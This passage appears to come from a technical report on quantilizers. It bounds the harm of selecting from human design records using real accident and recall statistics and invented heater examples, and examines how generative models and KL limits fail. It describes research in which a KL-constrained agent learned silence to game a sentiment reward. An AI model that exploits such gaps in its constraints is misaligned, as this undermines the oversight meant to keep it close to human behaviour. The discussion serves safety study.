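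The factor of 1/r is a worst case, which occurs when all the harm in the record comes from designs that fit the brief. Suppose 2 percent of the human heaters in the catalogue are for bathrooms, and that half of these are kind C and the other half are kind E, including every E heater in the catalogue. The average harm of the bathroom heaters is 0.1005, about 39 times the base rate, compared with a worst case of 50 times. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 applied to the bathroom heaters picks E every time, with an expected harm of 0.2. This is the same result as using q = 0.01 on the whole catalogue, even though q = 0.5 looks like very mild selection.

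The average could also be lower than in the rest of the record. If all the bathroom heaters were kind A, because engineers take more care when water is nearby, the expected harm would be zero. An engineer who measured the harm rate of bathroom heaters could use that rate in the limit and drop the factor of 1/r. The ten children's bicycles, though, would provide very little data for measuring their harm rate.

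Another solution is to ask people for new designs that fit the brief. GE's contest did this for one bracket, and r for that bracket is close to 1. But Whalen and colleagues cite an estimate that the entries took 14 person-years of labour.

### The case for and against human precedent

The main argument for a human base is that designers avoid many harms without writing them down. On some bicycles, the rider's toe can hit the front wheel in a tight turn. BikeCAD can check for this, but toe clearance is not among the ten performance figures in *FRAMED*, which cover weight, strength and stiffness. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that an unconstrained search on those figures can succeed trivially by shrinking the frame towards nothing, and a shorter frame brings the wheel closer to the pedals. A designer who checked the clearance left room for the rider's foot, and the file records that room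 without the reason for it. A program that imitates the designer will therefore usually leave room too.

The same argument applies to hazards that nobody has thought to list. Few people would write a rule against sharp blades on a handlebar, yet hardly any human-designed bicycle has them. A uniform base gives no such protection, and a script protects only against the hazards its author remembered. The difference between 5 percent and 92 percent in the geometric checks suggests that human designs have a large advantage, at least for faults that designers can see on the screen.

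An imitator can inherit this caution only if the designers knew about the harm and controlled it through something recorded in the file. Wall thickness in BikeCAD fails the second condition, because nearly every designer left it at the default. The default may reflect the programmer's expertise, but it is one person's judgement repeated thousands of times, made without knowing who would ride the bicycle. Older designs containing asbestos fail the first condition. Manufacturers put it in heaters for years before its dangers were widely understood, and an imitator drawing on records from that period would copy the practice.

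Selecting for high scores may also favor less cautious designs. An average designer leaves a margin of safety, but the lightest designs are likely to come from people who left the smallest margins. The limit on harm accounts for this, but it is reassuring only if the average harm across the record is low, and none of these datasets include the injury rates needed to check this.

A manufacturer could build a better base from its own approved products, for which it has test results, complaints and accident reports. This record would exclude jokes and early drafts, and its harm rate would cover the same designs that the quantilizer draws from. But it would also be small. If it contained 50 approved heaters in equal proportions, the harm multiplier couldn't exceed 50 at any q, and the quantilizer could only pick a heater that the company already sells.

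## How harmful human designs are, and how small q can be

Archives of human designs rarely record injuries, but regulators and researchers publish harm rates for some kinds of design. Multiplying such a rate by 1/q gives an upper limit on the expected harm rate of a quantilizer's designs, which shows how small q can be before that limit becomes unacceptable.

### Rates per design, per item and per year

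The base rate is an average over designs, so a published rate can be used directly in the formula only if it is also a rate per design, such as "8 designs in 1,000 turned out to be dangerous".

A rate per item in use can be very different from a rate per design, as with the archive of 100 heater designs, and real sales can be just as uneven. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) lists seven examples of recalled devices, including a laser with two units on the market and a tissue expander with about 4 million. The expander accounts for 92 percent of all the units.

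A yearly rate has to be multiplied by the years of use to give a lifetime rate. Collapse rates, for example, are usually per structure per year. Most bridges and many buildings are one-off designs, so a structure's lifetime rate is roughly a rate per design. The multiplication assumes that the risk stays constant. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, reports that this assumption is about right for bridge collapses caused by natural hazards, but that collapses from overloading tend to happen to older bridges.

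### Buildings and bridges

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, set a target for reliability. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reliability as meeting the specified requirements throughout a structure's design service life. Engineers express the target as a reliability index, β. The probability of failure is defined as the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below the mean (Vrouwenvelder, 2014). For ordinary buildings, the target is a β of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

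Real buildings collapse somewhat more often than that. In *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, Proske and Schmid (2022) estimate that 3.3 in a million buildings collapse each year worldwide, or about 17 in 100,000 over 50 years, excluding earthquakes and floods. Earthquakes destroyed between 30,000 and 115,000 houses a year from 2015 to 2020, which is 7 to 27 times the rate from other causes.

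The target and the collapse rate measure slightly different things. In the calculations, a failure means the load exceeds the strength at one point in one part of the structure, which may not cause a collapse. The calculations also generally leave out human error, which people often blame for the high collapse rates in some developing countries.

Other structures are less safe. Proske gives collapse rates of 1.17 in 10,000 per year for bridges and 8.14 in 10,000 for retaining walls, or about 0.6 percent and 4 percent over 50 years. Rivers are the main cause of bridge collapses, so a bridge's risk depends heavily on where it stands, which a design file may not record.

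### Medicines

Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2 percent) had left the market, 19 for safety reasons. Lexchin cites similar rates of 2.9 percent for the United States and 5.5 percent for the European Union, from different periods.

The rate of harmful designs depends heavily on what counts as harm. *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a library post on a 2017 study by Downing and colleagues, covers 222 new medicines approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only three (1.4 percent) were later withdrawn over safety concerns, but 71 (32 percent) were withdrawn, received a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind), or were the subject of a safety communication. A medicine with a boxed warning may still do far more good than harm, so 32 percent overstates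 the rate of bad designs.

*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate among 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 42 had left the market, but only one (0.2 percent of the 498) for a stated safety reason. The manufacturers of the other 41 gave commercial reasons. Safety problems may have contributed to some of these withdrawals, because *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) found that companies sometimes drop a drug for both commercial and safety reasons. Many of the 498 are also quite new, so they have had less time to be withdrawn.

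### Medical devices

Most medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared through this pathway between 2008 and 2017. By the end of 2019, 10.7 percent had been recalled, and 216 devices (0.8 percent) had had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, which means a reasonable probability of serious injury or death. Among 310 higher-risk devices that had gone through premarket approval, a stricter process that requires clinical trials, 16 (5.2 percent) had had a Class I recall.

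Recalls are an imperfect measure of bad design. Dhawan and colleagues' examples include a suture recalled because a packaging machine had made holes in the wrapping, and the laser with two units, recalled because its label lacked a danger symbol. A harmful device may also escape recall if nobody reports the injuries.

Recall rates vary widely among medical devices. Dubin and colleagues' figures imply Class I recalls for 0.11 percent of 510(k) devices in orthopaedics but 3.4 percent in anaesthesia. At q = 0.1, the limits would be 1.1 percent and 34 percent. As with the bathroom heaters, an engineer designing a particular kind of device needs the rate for that kind.

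### What is left after multiplying by 1/q

The table below multiplies each rate by 1/q to give an upper limit on the chance of drawing a design with the stated outcome. A dash means the limit is 100 percent or more, so it rules nothing out.

| Outcome | Base rate | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building fails within 50 years (Eurocode target) | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
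| Building collapses within 50 years (observed) | 0.017% | 0.17% | 1.7% | 17% |
| EU medicine leaves the market for a stated safety reason | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | – |
| Heater in the invented catalogue seriously injures its user | 0.255% | 2.6% | 26% | – |
| Bridge collapses within 50 years (observed) | 0.6% | 6% | 59% | – |
| 510(k) device has a Class I recall | 0.8% | 8% | 76% | – |
| Canadian medicine leaves the market | 4.2% | 42% | – | – |
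| Device with premarket approval has a Class I recall | 5.2% | 52% | – | – |
| US medicine has any later safety event | 32% | – | – | – |

The limit rules nothing out once q is as small as the base rate. It stops being useful at much larger values of q, since few manufacturers would accept an 8 percent chance that a new device will need the most serious kind of recall. Of the fields in the table, only ordinary buildings allow strong selection while the limit is still useful.

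These figures are worst cases. However, the observed rates describe approved designs, so they apply to new designs only if the new designs go through the same trials and inspections.

### How many clean records a low rate requires

A manufacturer may believe that its own designs are much safer than the ones in the table. Suppose it examines n designs drawn independently from the base distribution and finds none harmful. If the true rate of harmful designs were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

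In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 300 trouble-free operations can't rule out a complication rate of 1 percent.

A quantilizer can multiply the rate of harmful designs by as much as 1/q, and the uncertainty in that rate by the same factor. After n clean records, the upper limit on the chance of drawing a harmful design is 3/(nq). To get this limit below a level t, the manufacturer needs more than 3/(qt) clean records.

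| Level to certify, t | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

Dhawan and colleagues counted 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) pathway in the 16 years from 2008 to 2023. At that rate, the FDA would take about a century to clear 300,000 devices.

The designs would also have to be much safer than the certificate requires. With q = 0.01 and t = 0.001, the base rate must be below 1 in 100,000. At exactly that rate, the chance of finding 300,000 clean records is only 5 percent, while at a rate of 1 in a million it is 74 percent. Buildings that exactly met the Eurocode target would produce about 22 failures among 300,000.

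A small record can be free of serious injuries by luck. An engineer who followed 100 human heaters, each with one user, would see none 77 percent of the time. The upper limit on the base rate would then be 3 percent, and the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would be 30 percent. The quantilizer's actual rate is 2.45 percent, but the engineer could not show this.

Other evidence can replace some of the records. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) discusses how to combine a clean result with prior information. For example, if physical tests on similar designs were as convincing as 200,000 clean records, another 100,000 clean records would be enough. The manufacturer would also need fewer records for a best estimate than for a 95 percent limit. If it started by treating every possible rate as equally likely, its estimate after n clean records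 would be 1/(n + 2), which falls to 1 in 100,000 after about 100,000 records. But the estimate depends on that starting assumption and gives less assurance than the limit.

Another option is to test the quantilizer's own output. About 3,000 clean draws would certify a level of 1 in 1,000, because the result doesn't have to be multiplied by 1/q. But these may be new designs that need years of use before anyone knows whether they are harmful, while designs in a record may already have a history. The result would also hold only for the score and the q used in the test, whereas a clean record of human designs supports a limit for every score.

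The rule of 3/n does not account for how much harm each harmful design does. If the worst flaw could injure 10,000 people, 300,000 clean records would show only that human designs cause fewer than 0.1 injuries each on average. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's limit would be 10 injuries per design.

### Designs that share their faults

The rule also assumes that the records are independent, but engineers copy one another. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. They traced the claims of equivalence back to 400 earlier devices, 97 percent of which descended from six meshes on sale before 1976.

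Those six have 387 descendants. If 387 independent designs were all clean, the upper limit on the rate would be 0.8 percent. If each descendant shared the faults of its ancestor, there would be only six independent observations, and the limit would be 39 percent. The right limit should be somewhere in between, since manufacturers change their designs.

Faults seem to pass from one device to the next. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) reports that devices whose manufacturers had relied on a predecessor with a Class I recall had 6.4 times the Class I recall risk of matched devices whose manufacturers had not. A University of Minnesota research brief on more than 35,000 devices reports a smaller effect for recalls of all kinds. Devices that cited three or more predecessors with an ongoing recall were about 81 percent more likely to be recalled than devices that cited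 none. These findings are a warning about human precedent in general, because the 510(k) pathway accepts new devices for resembling old ones.

When records come in families, a standard rough correction multiplies the number of records needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of designs in each family and ρ is the correlation in harm between two members. For families of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the requirement of 300,000 records becomes about 3.3 million. If the members of each family were identical, 30 million records would be needed.

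### Harms that take years to appear

A design may seem harmless only because its harm has not appeared yet. Half of the drugs withdrawn in Canada had been on the market for more than three and a half years. Synthetic salmon calcitonin, which Health Canada linked to cancer, was sold for 21 years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20 percent chance of acquiring a boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years, and that only half of new boxed warnings come in the first seven years.

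If only a fraction F of the harmful designs have been identified so far, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(nF). For drugs that had all been on sale for three and a half years, F might be about a half, which would double the number of designs needed to reach the same limit. If the designs also came in families of 100 identical ones, the number needed would rise from 300,000 to 60 million.

Dubin and colleagues adjust for how long devices had been on sale and estimate that a 510(k) device has a 0.9 percent chance of a Class I recall within nine years, slightly above the raw figure of 0.8 percent. But no such adjustment can detect harms that take longer to appear than the longest period of observation.

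Ingenol mebutate, a gel for the skin condition actinic keratosis, was the only EU medicine in Bouwman and colleagues' study to be withdrawn for a stated safety reason. Its developers had tested it on 1,165 people, none of them for more than three days. It left the market eight years after approval because of a higher incidence of skin cancer. A much larger trial of the same length would probably also have missed the higher incidence.

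### Choosing q

The simplest way to set q, suggested in *Embedded Agency*, is to choose an acceptable expected error and divide the average error of the base by it. The same division works for harm. If the limit is a 1 percent chance of a harmful design, q can be as low as 0.017 for building collapses. For Class I recalls of 510(k) devices, it can't go below 0.76, which allows hardly any selection. For Canadian medicines, no value of q meets the limit, because imitating human designs without any selection already exceeds it.

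When the only evidence is that none of n designs caused harm, the smallest permissible q is 3/(nt), where t is the harm budget. If someone had followed all 4,512 bicycles in *BIKED* and found no harmful ones, a budget of 1 percent would permit a q of about 0.07. A manufacturer with 50 clean heater designs has an upper limit of about 6 percent on the harm rate, so it couldn't certify even imitation under a 1 percent budget.

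A disadvantage of a budget is that it doesn't depend on how much there is to gain. The alternative is to decide how much harm a higher score is worth, as in the earlier trade-off between the heaters' scores and their average error.

Suppose an engineer selects building frames for low cost. The savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €20,000, and a collapse would cost €20 million, including a value for lives lost. At the observed collapse rate, an average human design has an expected collapse cost of €3,300 over 50 years.

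| q | Average saving | Limit on expected cost of collapse | Guaranteed net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | €3,300 | −€3,300 |
| 0.27 | €24,500 | €12,200 | €12,300 |
| 0.1 | €35,100 | €33,000 | €2,100 |
| 0.01 | €53,300 | €330,000 | −€276,700 |

Cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the limit on harm by ten but raises the average saving by only about 50%. The best q is 0.27, which is mild selection, even though buildings have the lowest observed harm rate in the earlier table. If savings had a heavier tail than a bell curve, stronger selection would gain more.

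The guaranteed value is the average score of the designs the quantilizer keeps, after a fixed deduction from their total. Keeping one more design therefore raises the guaranteed value if that design scores above it and lowers it if the design scores below it, so q is best set where adding the next design would no longer raise the guaranteed value. At q = 0.27, the frame at the cut-off saves about €12,300, the same as the guaranteed value. The same test gives the earlier answer of q = 0.2 for the heaters with an average error of 0.1. The guaranteed value there is 2.8, so heater C, which scores 3, is worth keeping and heater B, which scores 2, is not.

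Both methods require someone to measure harm before choosing q. *Embedded Agency* warns that apparent gains can end in sudden failure, which is a risk for anyone tempted to lower q gradually and observe the results instead.

The heater example shows why trial and error gives so little warning of harm. Suppose an engineer tries q = 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 in turn, each time giving one heater to one user. The expected score rises at every step. The chance of no serious injury is 91 percent over the first four steps and 73 percent over all five, even though the last heater has a one in five chance of injuring its user. An engineer can avoid this problem by fixing q in advance and lowering it only after getting new evidence about harm. Under the rule of 3/n, halving q while keeping the same risk budget takes twice as many clean records.

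## What becomes of the limit when a model stands in for the record

A quantilizer that draws from a record of human designs can only pick something people have already made. An engineer who wants new designs would instead draw from a generative model trained on the record. The limit on expected harm is then 1/q times the average harm of the model's designs, and nobody has accident statistics for those. To relate the limit to human designs, the engineer needs a measure of how far the model departs from them.

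The most dangerous departures are unprecedented designs, meaning those that human engineers would never produce, such as heater F. The model is meant to produce designs that are missing from the archive but that engineers might easily have produced, and these do not count as unprecedented.

### Two corrected limits

Let R(x) be the probability that the model gives to design x, and P(x) its probability under the human base. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of designs. Suppose this distance is at most e and no design has a hidden harm above M. The model's average harm exceeds the base rate by the sum of (R(x) − P(x))h(x) over all designs. Leaving out the designs that the model makes too rarely can only increase this sum. For the rest, h(x) is at most M and the differences R(x) − P(x) add up to at most e, so the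 excess is at most eM. The quantilizer multiplies the model's average harm by at most 1/q, which gives

expected hidden harm ≤ (base rate + eM)/q.

Selection therefore magnifies the model's error by the same factor as the harm in the human base.

Suppose a model reproduces the heater catalogue exactly, except that it moves 0.1 percent of its probability from A to F. Here M is 1 and e is 0.001. At q = 0.01, F makes up 10 percent of the draw and E the other 90 percent, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is above the limit of 0.255 that holds for an exact base. If the model moves 1 percent instead, F fills the top 1 percent, and every heater drawn injures its user.

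| q | Limit for an exact base | Harm with 0.1% moved to F | Corrected limit | Harm with 1% moved to F | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00255 | 0.00355 | 0.00355 | 0.01255 | 0.01255 |
| 0.1 | 0.0255 | 0.0345 | 0.0355 | 0.124 | 0.1255 |
| 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.28 | 0.355 | 1 | 1.255 |

At q = 0.01, the expected score rises from 5 with an exact base to 5.4 with the first model and 9 with the second, so an engineer who watched only the score would mistake the models' errors for improvements.

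The correction depends on M, so it is weak when a single design could do enormous damage. If an unprecedented heater could injure 10,000 people, a model that gave it a probability of one in a million would add 0.01 injuries to the average. At q = 0.01, that becomes one extra injury per heater.

A second correction does not use M. Suppose the model never makes a design more than K times as probable as it is among human designs. Then Q(x) ≤ R(x)/q ≤ KP(x)/q, so the harm multiplier is K/q. For example, a model that moves 1 percent of its probability from A to E doubles E's share, so K is 2. At q = 0.1, the expected harm is 0.044 and the limit is 0.051, whereas the limit based on total variation distance is 0.1255.

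If the model gives F any probability, no finite K covers the error, because F's human share is zero. Treating unprecedented designs separately lets one combine the two corrections. If the model gives those designs a total probability of u, and overstates the probability of every other design by a factor of at most K, expected harm is at most (K × base rate + uM)/q. To keep the contribution of unprecedented heaters below 1 injury in 1,000 at q = 0.01, u must be below 1 in 100,000.

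### What training controls

Engineers usually train generative models by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it, adjusting the model to make the recorded designs as probable as possible. With enough data, this makes the KL divergence from the human base to the model small. This divergence is the average of ln(P(x)/R(x)) over human designs, whereas the KL penalties on selection described earlier average over the new distribution. People never make unprecedented designs, so those designs affect the training average only by taking probability away from human ones.

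Suppose the divergence is k and the model gives unprecedented designs a total probability of u. Human designs then share the remaining 1 − u. The divergence is smallest when the model scales them all down by the same factor, and it then equals −ln(1 − u). So u can be as large as 1 − exp(−k). Even a divergence as small as 0.02 permits a u of almost 2 percent, about twice what is needed to fill the top 1 percent.

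A small divergence doesn't give a useful K either. With k = 0.02, a human design that comes up once in a million draws could also rise to nearly 2 percent of draws, which would make K about 20,000.

The heaters show how poorly this divergence tracks danger.

| Model | KL divergence from the human base | K | Expected harm at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Moves all of E's 1% to A | Infinite | 1.02 | 0.01 |
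| Moves 1% from A to E | 0.003 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Moves 0.1% from A to F | 0.001 | Infinite | 0.28 |
| Moves 1% from A to F | 0.010 | Infinite | 1 |

The safest model has the worst divergence, because it never produces E, a heater that people sometimes make. A model could easily omit E by accident. An engineer with 100 records has a 37 percent chance of having no E among them, and a model that matched those records exactly would then never produce one.

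Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure coverage by how often an example drawn from the data is at least N times as probable in the data as in the model. Maximum likelihood makes such examples rare, so drawing many samples from the model has a good chance of finding the good answers that the data contain. Limiting harm requires controlling the opposite ratio, the model's probability divided by the human one. A model with good coverage has lost few useful designs but may still have gained dangerous ones.

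Nobody can measure k directly, because calculating it requires the true human probability of each design. The usual test measures how probable the model makes designs held back from training, but the result depends on the natural variety of human designs as well as on k. Chen and colleagues also show that k tends to grow with the number of steps in which a model writes its output. For one simple family of models, they prove that the divergence can be at least H/(4n), where H is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples. For a model trained on the 4,512 bicycles in *BIKED* that draws each design in 100 steps, that would be about 0.0055. With that divergence, unprecedented designs could fill just over half of the top 1 percent.

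Training could instead aim to minimize the reverse divergence, which is the average of ln(R(x)/P(x)) over the model's own designs. This is infinite if the model gives any probability to F. But this training requires the human probability of each design it uses. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study this kind of training for one AI system learning from another, where the teacher's probabilities are available. Some of their guarantees also assume a cap on the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's for any sequence of actions, which is the same condition as a finite K. A design record lists designs without their probabilities, so it isn't enough to carry out this training or to establish the cap.

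### Why models produce unprecedented designs

A model may be too simple to represent what people do. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that can only spread its probability evenly over a rectangle. Maximum likelihood picks the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, even if much of the rectangle is invalid.

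Suppose that heaters vary only in power and casing thickness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Engineers always make the thickness at least as large as the power, and their designs are spread evenly over the triangle this allows. The model spreads its designs evenly over the smallest rectangle around the engineers' designs, which is close to the whole square. Half of the model's heaters therefore have thinner casings than any engineer would allow. The divergence k is ln 2, or 0.69, so u is at its maximum of 1 − exp(−0.69), or 50 percent. If the score is power minus thickness, every unprecedented heater outscores every human one, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 draws only unprecedented heaters.

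Neural networks are much more flexible than rectangles, but they make errors too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on a model's error rate that holds even when the training data contain no errors. They use the model as a classifier that calls an output valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and apply it to an equal mix of valid outputs and random errors. If the model is well calibrated and possible errors greatly outnumber valid outputs, the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. For example, if the classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time, the model is wrong at least about 10 percent of the time.

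This bound matters most where a record doesn't show what makes a design valid. In *BIKED*, for example, nearly every file has the same default wall thicknesses. A model can avoid errors by copying its training examples, but then it produces nothing new. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its data will either produce invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range.

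### Why the errors rank highly

An unprecedented design is a problem for a quantilizer only if it scores well. If a model gives 1 percent of its probability to a heater that produces no heat, the quantilizer discards that design because it scores poorly. The model's high-scoring errors survive selection and make up a larger share of the designs that remain.

High-scoring errors are likely because breaking a safety constraint that the score omits often saves money or weight. The same effect led the maximizer to F. Here the model generates the dangerous options, and the quantilizer can keep them because they score well.

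This can happen even if unprecedented designs don't score higher on average. Suppose the scores of human designs follow a bell curve, and the model gives 1 percent of its probability to unprecedented designs, whose scores have the same average but vary twice as widely.

| q | Share of the draw that is unprecedented |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 12% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 98% |

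Because the errors' scores vary more, errors remain at extreme scores where human designs become very rare. At q = 0.1, the share of errors among the quantilizer's draws is well below the 10 percent that the worst case allows. At q = 0.0001, the quantilizer almost never draws a human design. Checking a sample of the model's ordinary output would give little warning of this, because 99 percent of that output is still faultless.

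### The theorem on novel situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied the same problem in AI agents that act over a long period. They found that a KL limit, which keeps a reward-seeking agent close to a base model that imitates people, may not keep the agent close to the people themselves.

One reason is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. Suppose a heater model gives a probability of 1 percent to F, a heater that human engineers never make, and a selection rule copies the model. The rule's divergence from the model is zero, and the divergence from human engineers to the model is about 0.01. But the divergence from the rule to human engineers is infinite, because the rule sometimes makes F. Caps on likelihood ratios do combine, since factors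 of 1/q and K multiply to K/q, but maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee a cap of K.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that might predict the demonstrators' actions, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it observes more actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that if something happens that has never happened before, then for any level of reward below the best achievable, some policy exceeds that level and stays close to the imitator. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most the total length of three programs plus a small constant. These programs specify the reward, the new event and a number that depends on the target level of reward. If all three are short, the agent can pursue nearly maximal reward within a small KL limit.

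The proof starts from any program that predicts the demonstrators and adds an instruction to switch to pursuing the reward once the new event has happened. Before the event, the altered program makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so past data cannot change its weight relative to the original. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, that relative weight is about one in a million. When the event happens, the imitator gives at least roughly that much probability to pursuing the reward, even if the demonstrators would never do so.

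If the imitator gives reward-seeking a probability of one in a million, an agent with a KL budget of 20 bits can pursue the reward with certainty. A quantilizer that chose among whole courses of action would be safer at moderate values of q, because it could not make any course of action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does. But with q = 0.000001, it might do nothing except pursue the reward.

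More training data hardly helps. It changes the bound only because simple events are more likely to have happened already, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also imitate people without using any of its budget until an unprecedented event occurs, then use all of it.

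The theorem is about high reward, and it implies danger only if near-maximal reward is bad for people. It also relies on an imitator that no computer could run exactly.

A limit on total variation distance would be even worse as a restraint on the agent. The paper proves that under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more probable, even if the imitator is perfect. With the heaters, an agent limited to a distance of 0.01 would move 1 percent of the probability from A to F. Total variation distance is useful for describing a model's error, but limiting it doesn't prevent a search from choosing an unprecedented design.

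### The experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves similarly by training an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's base model. A second program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word.

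The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers trained it three times with 20 nats and four times with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned to earn much less reward than in the others.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. It used many of its nats at the start, but staying silent after that used few more, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. Ten nats were too few for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still moved towards silence.

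A policy with a divergence of 10 nats can consist entirely of behaviour that the base model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They infer that the agent was further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody measured how often human teachers respond this way.

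They also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total budgets. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20. A lower divergence per token therefore didn't make the agent behave more like the base model.

GPT-3.5-turbo then judged pairs of conversations, with margins of error between about 2 and 5 percentage points.

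| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The experiment shows that an agent with a small KL budget can behave in ways that look nothing like ordinary teaching. The test was small, with one reward, six usable runs and a single AI judge, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm every step of their theory. They argue that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple, and that an imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. Silence was simple and probably optimal in this experiment, but its being optimal isn't what made it simple.

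### From conversations to single designs

The lack of a triangle inequality affects design searches as much as agents, because it is a fact about distributions. The theorem on novel situations applies less directly to design searches. It relies on the agent taking a sequence of actions, during which it can wait for something unprecedented, whereas a search for one heater produces a single design.

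An unfamiliar brief could have a similar effect. If nobody has designed a heater for a submarine, the record contains little evidence about which submarine heaters engineers would refuse to make. A model that writes a design step by step might also reach an odd half-finished shape with no good precedent for finishing it. These are analogies, and the theorem doesn't prove that either problem occurs in design models.

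Real models may also spread probability less widely than the ideal imitator. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted neural networks to demonstrations of movement tasks by maximum likelihood. In situations unlike those demonstrated, the networks became overconfident and predicted actions with almost no variation. A design model with this fault might give a dangerous submarine heater no probability, or produce the same dangerous one every time.

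The agent also incurred a penalty once for starting a silent conversation and then collected many rewards, whereas a single design has only one score. The strength of selection matters too. If Mixtral produced silent conversations once in 22,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would produce them at most once in 220. An engineer can also test a design before building it, while an agent's actions take effect as it takes them.

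Some replies to the paper question whether closeness to people should be the aim. In a LessWrong thread with the same title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the approach fails once someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. A third thought that rewards generalize further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce one. Engineers can likewise measure the strength of a bracket whose shape they would never have thought of. A quantilizer with an exact human base distribution gives up such brackets, while one that uses a model of human designs recovers some of them, but only by accepting unprecedented designs.

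A commenter on another thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggested that a KL penalty keeps an AI's sentences natural but does little to restrain its plans. The equivalent in design would be a heater whose parts each look ordinary but are dangerous together, like the earlier one with a hot element, a slow thermostat and a thin casing.

Plain imitation looks much safer than selection. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and gives reasons to think they fail. The heater figures fit this contrast. If a model gives F a probability of 1 percent, designs drawn from it would injure about 13 users in 1,000 under plain imitation (q = 1), and all of them at q = 0.01.

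Later work tries to keep the benefits of optimization by treating novelty as a warning. Cohen and colleagues proposed an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead describes an agent that maximizes its expected reward almost all the time. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a very large loss is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from anything unfamiliar and risks a large loss by its own estimate. When its expected reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

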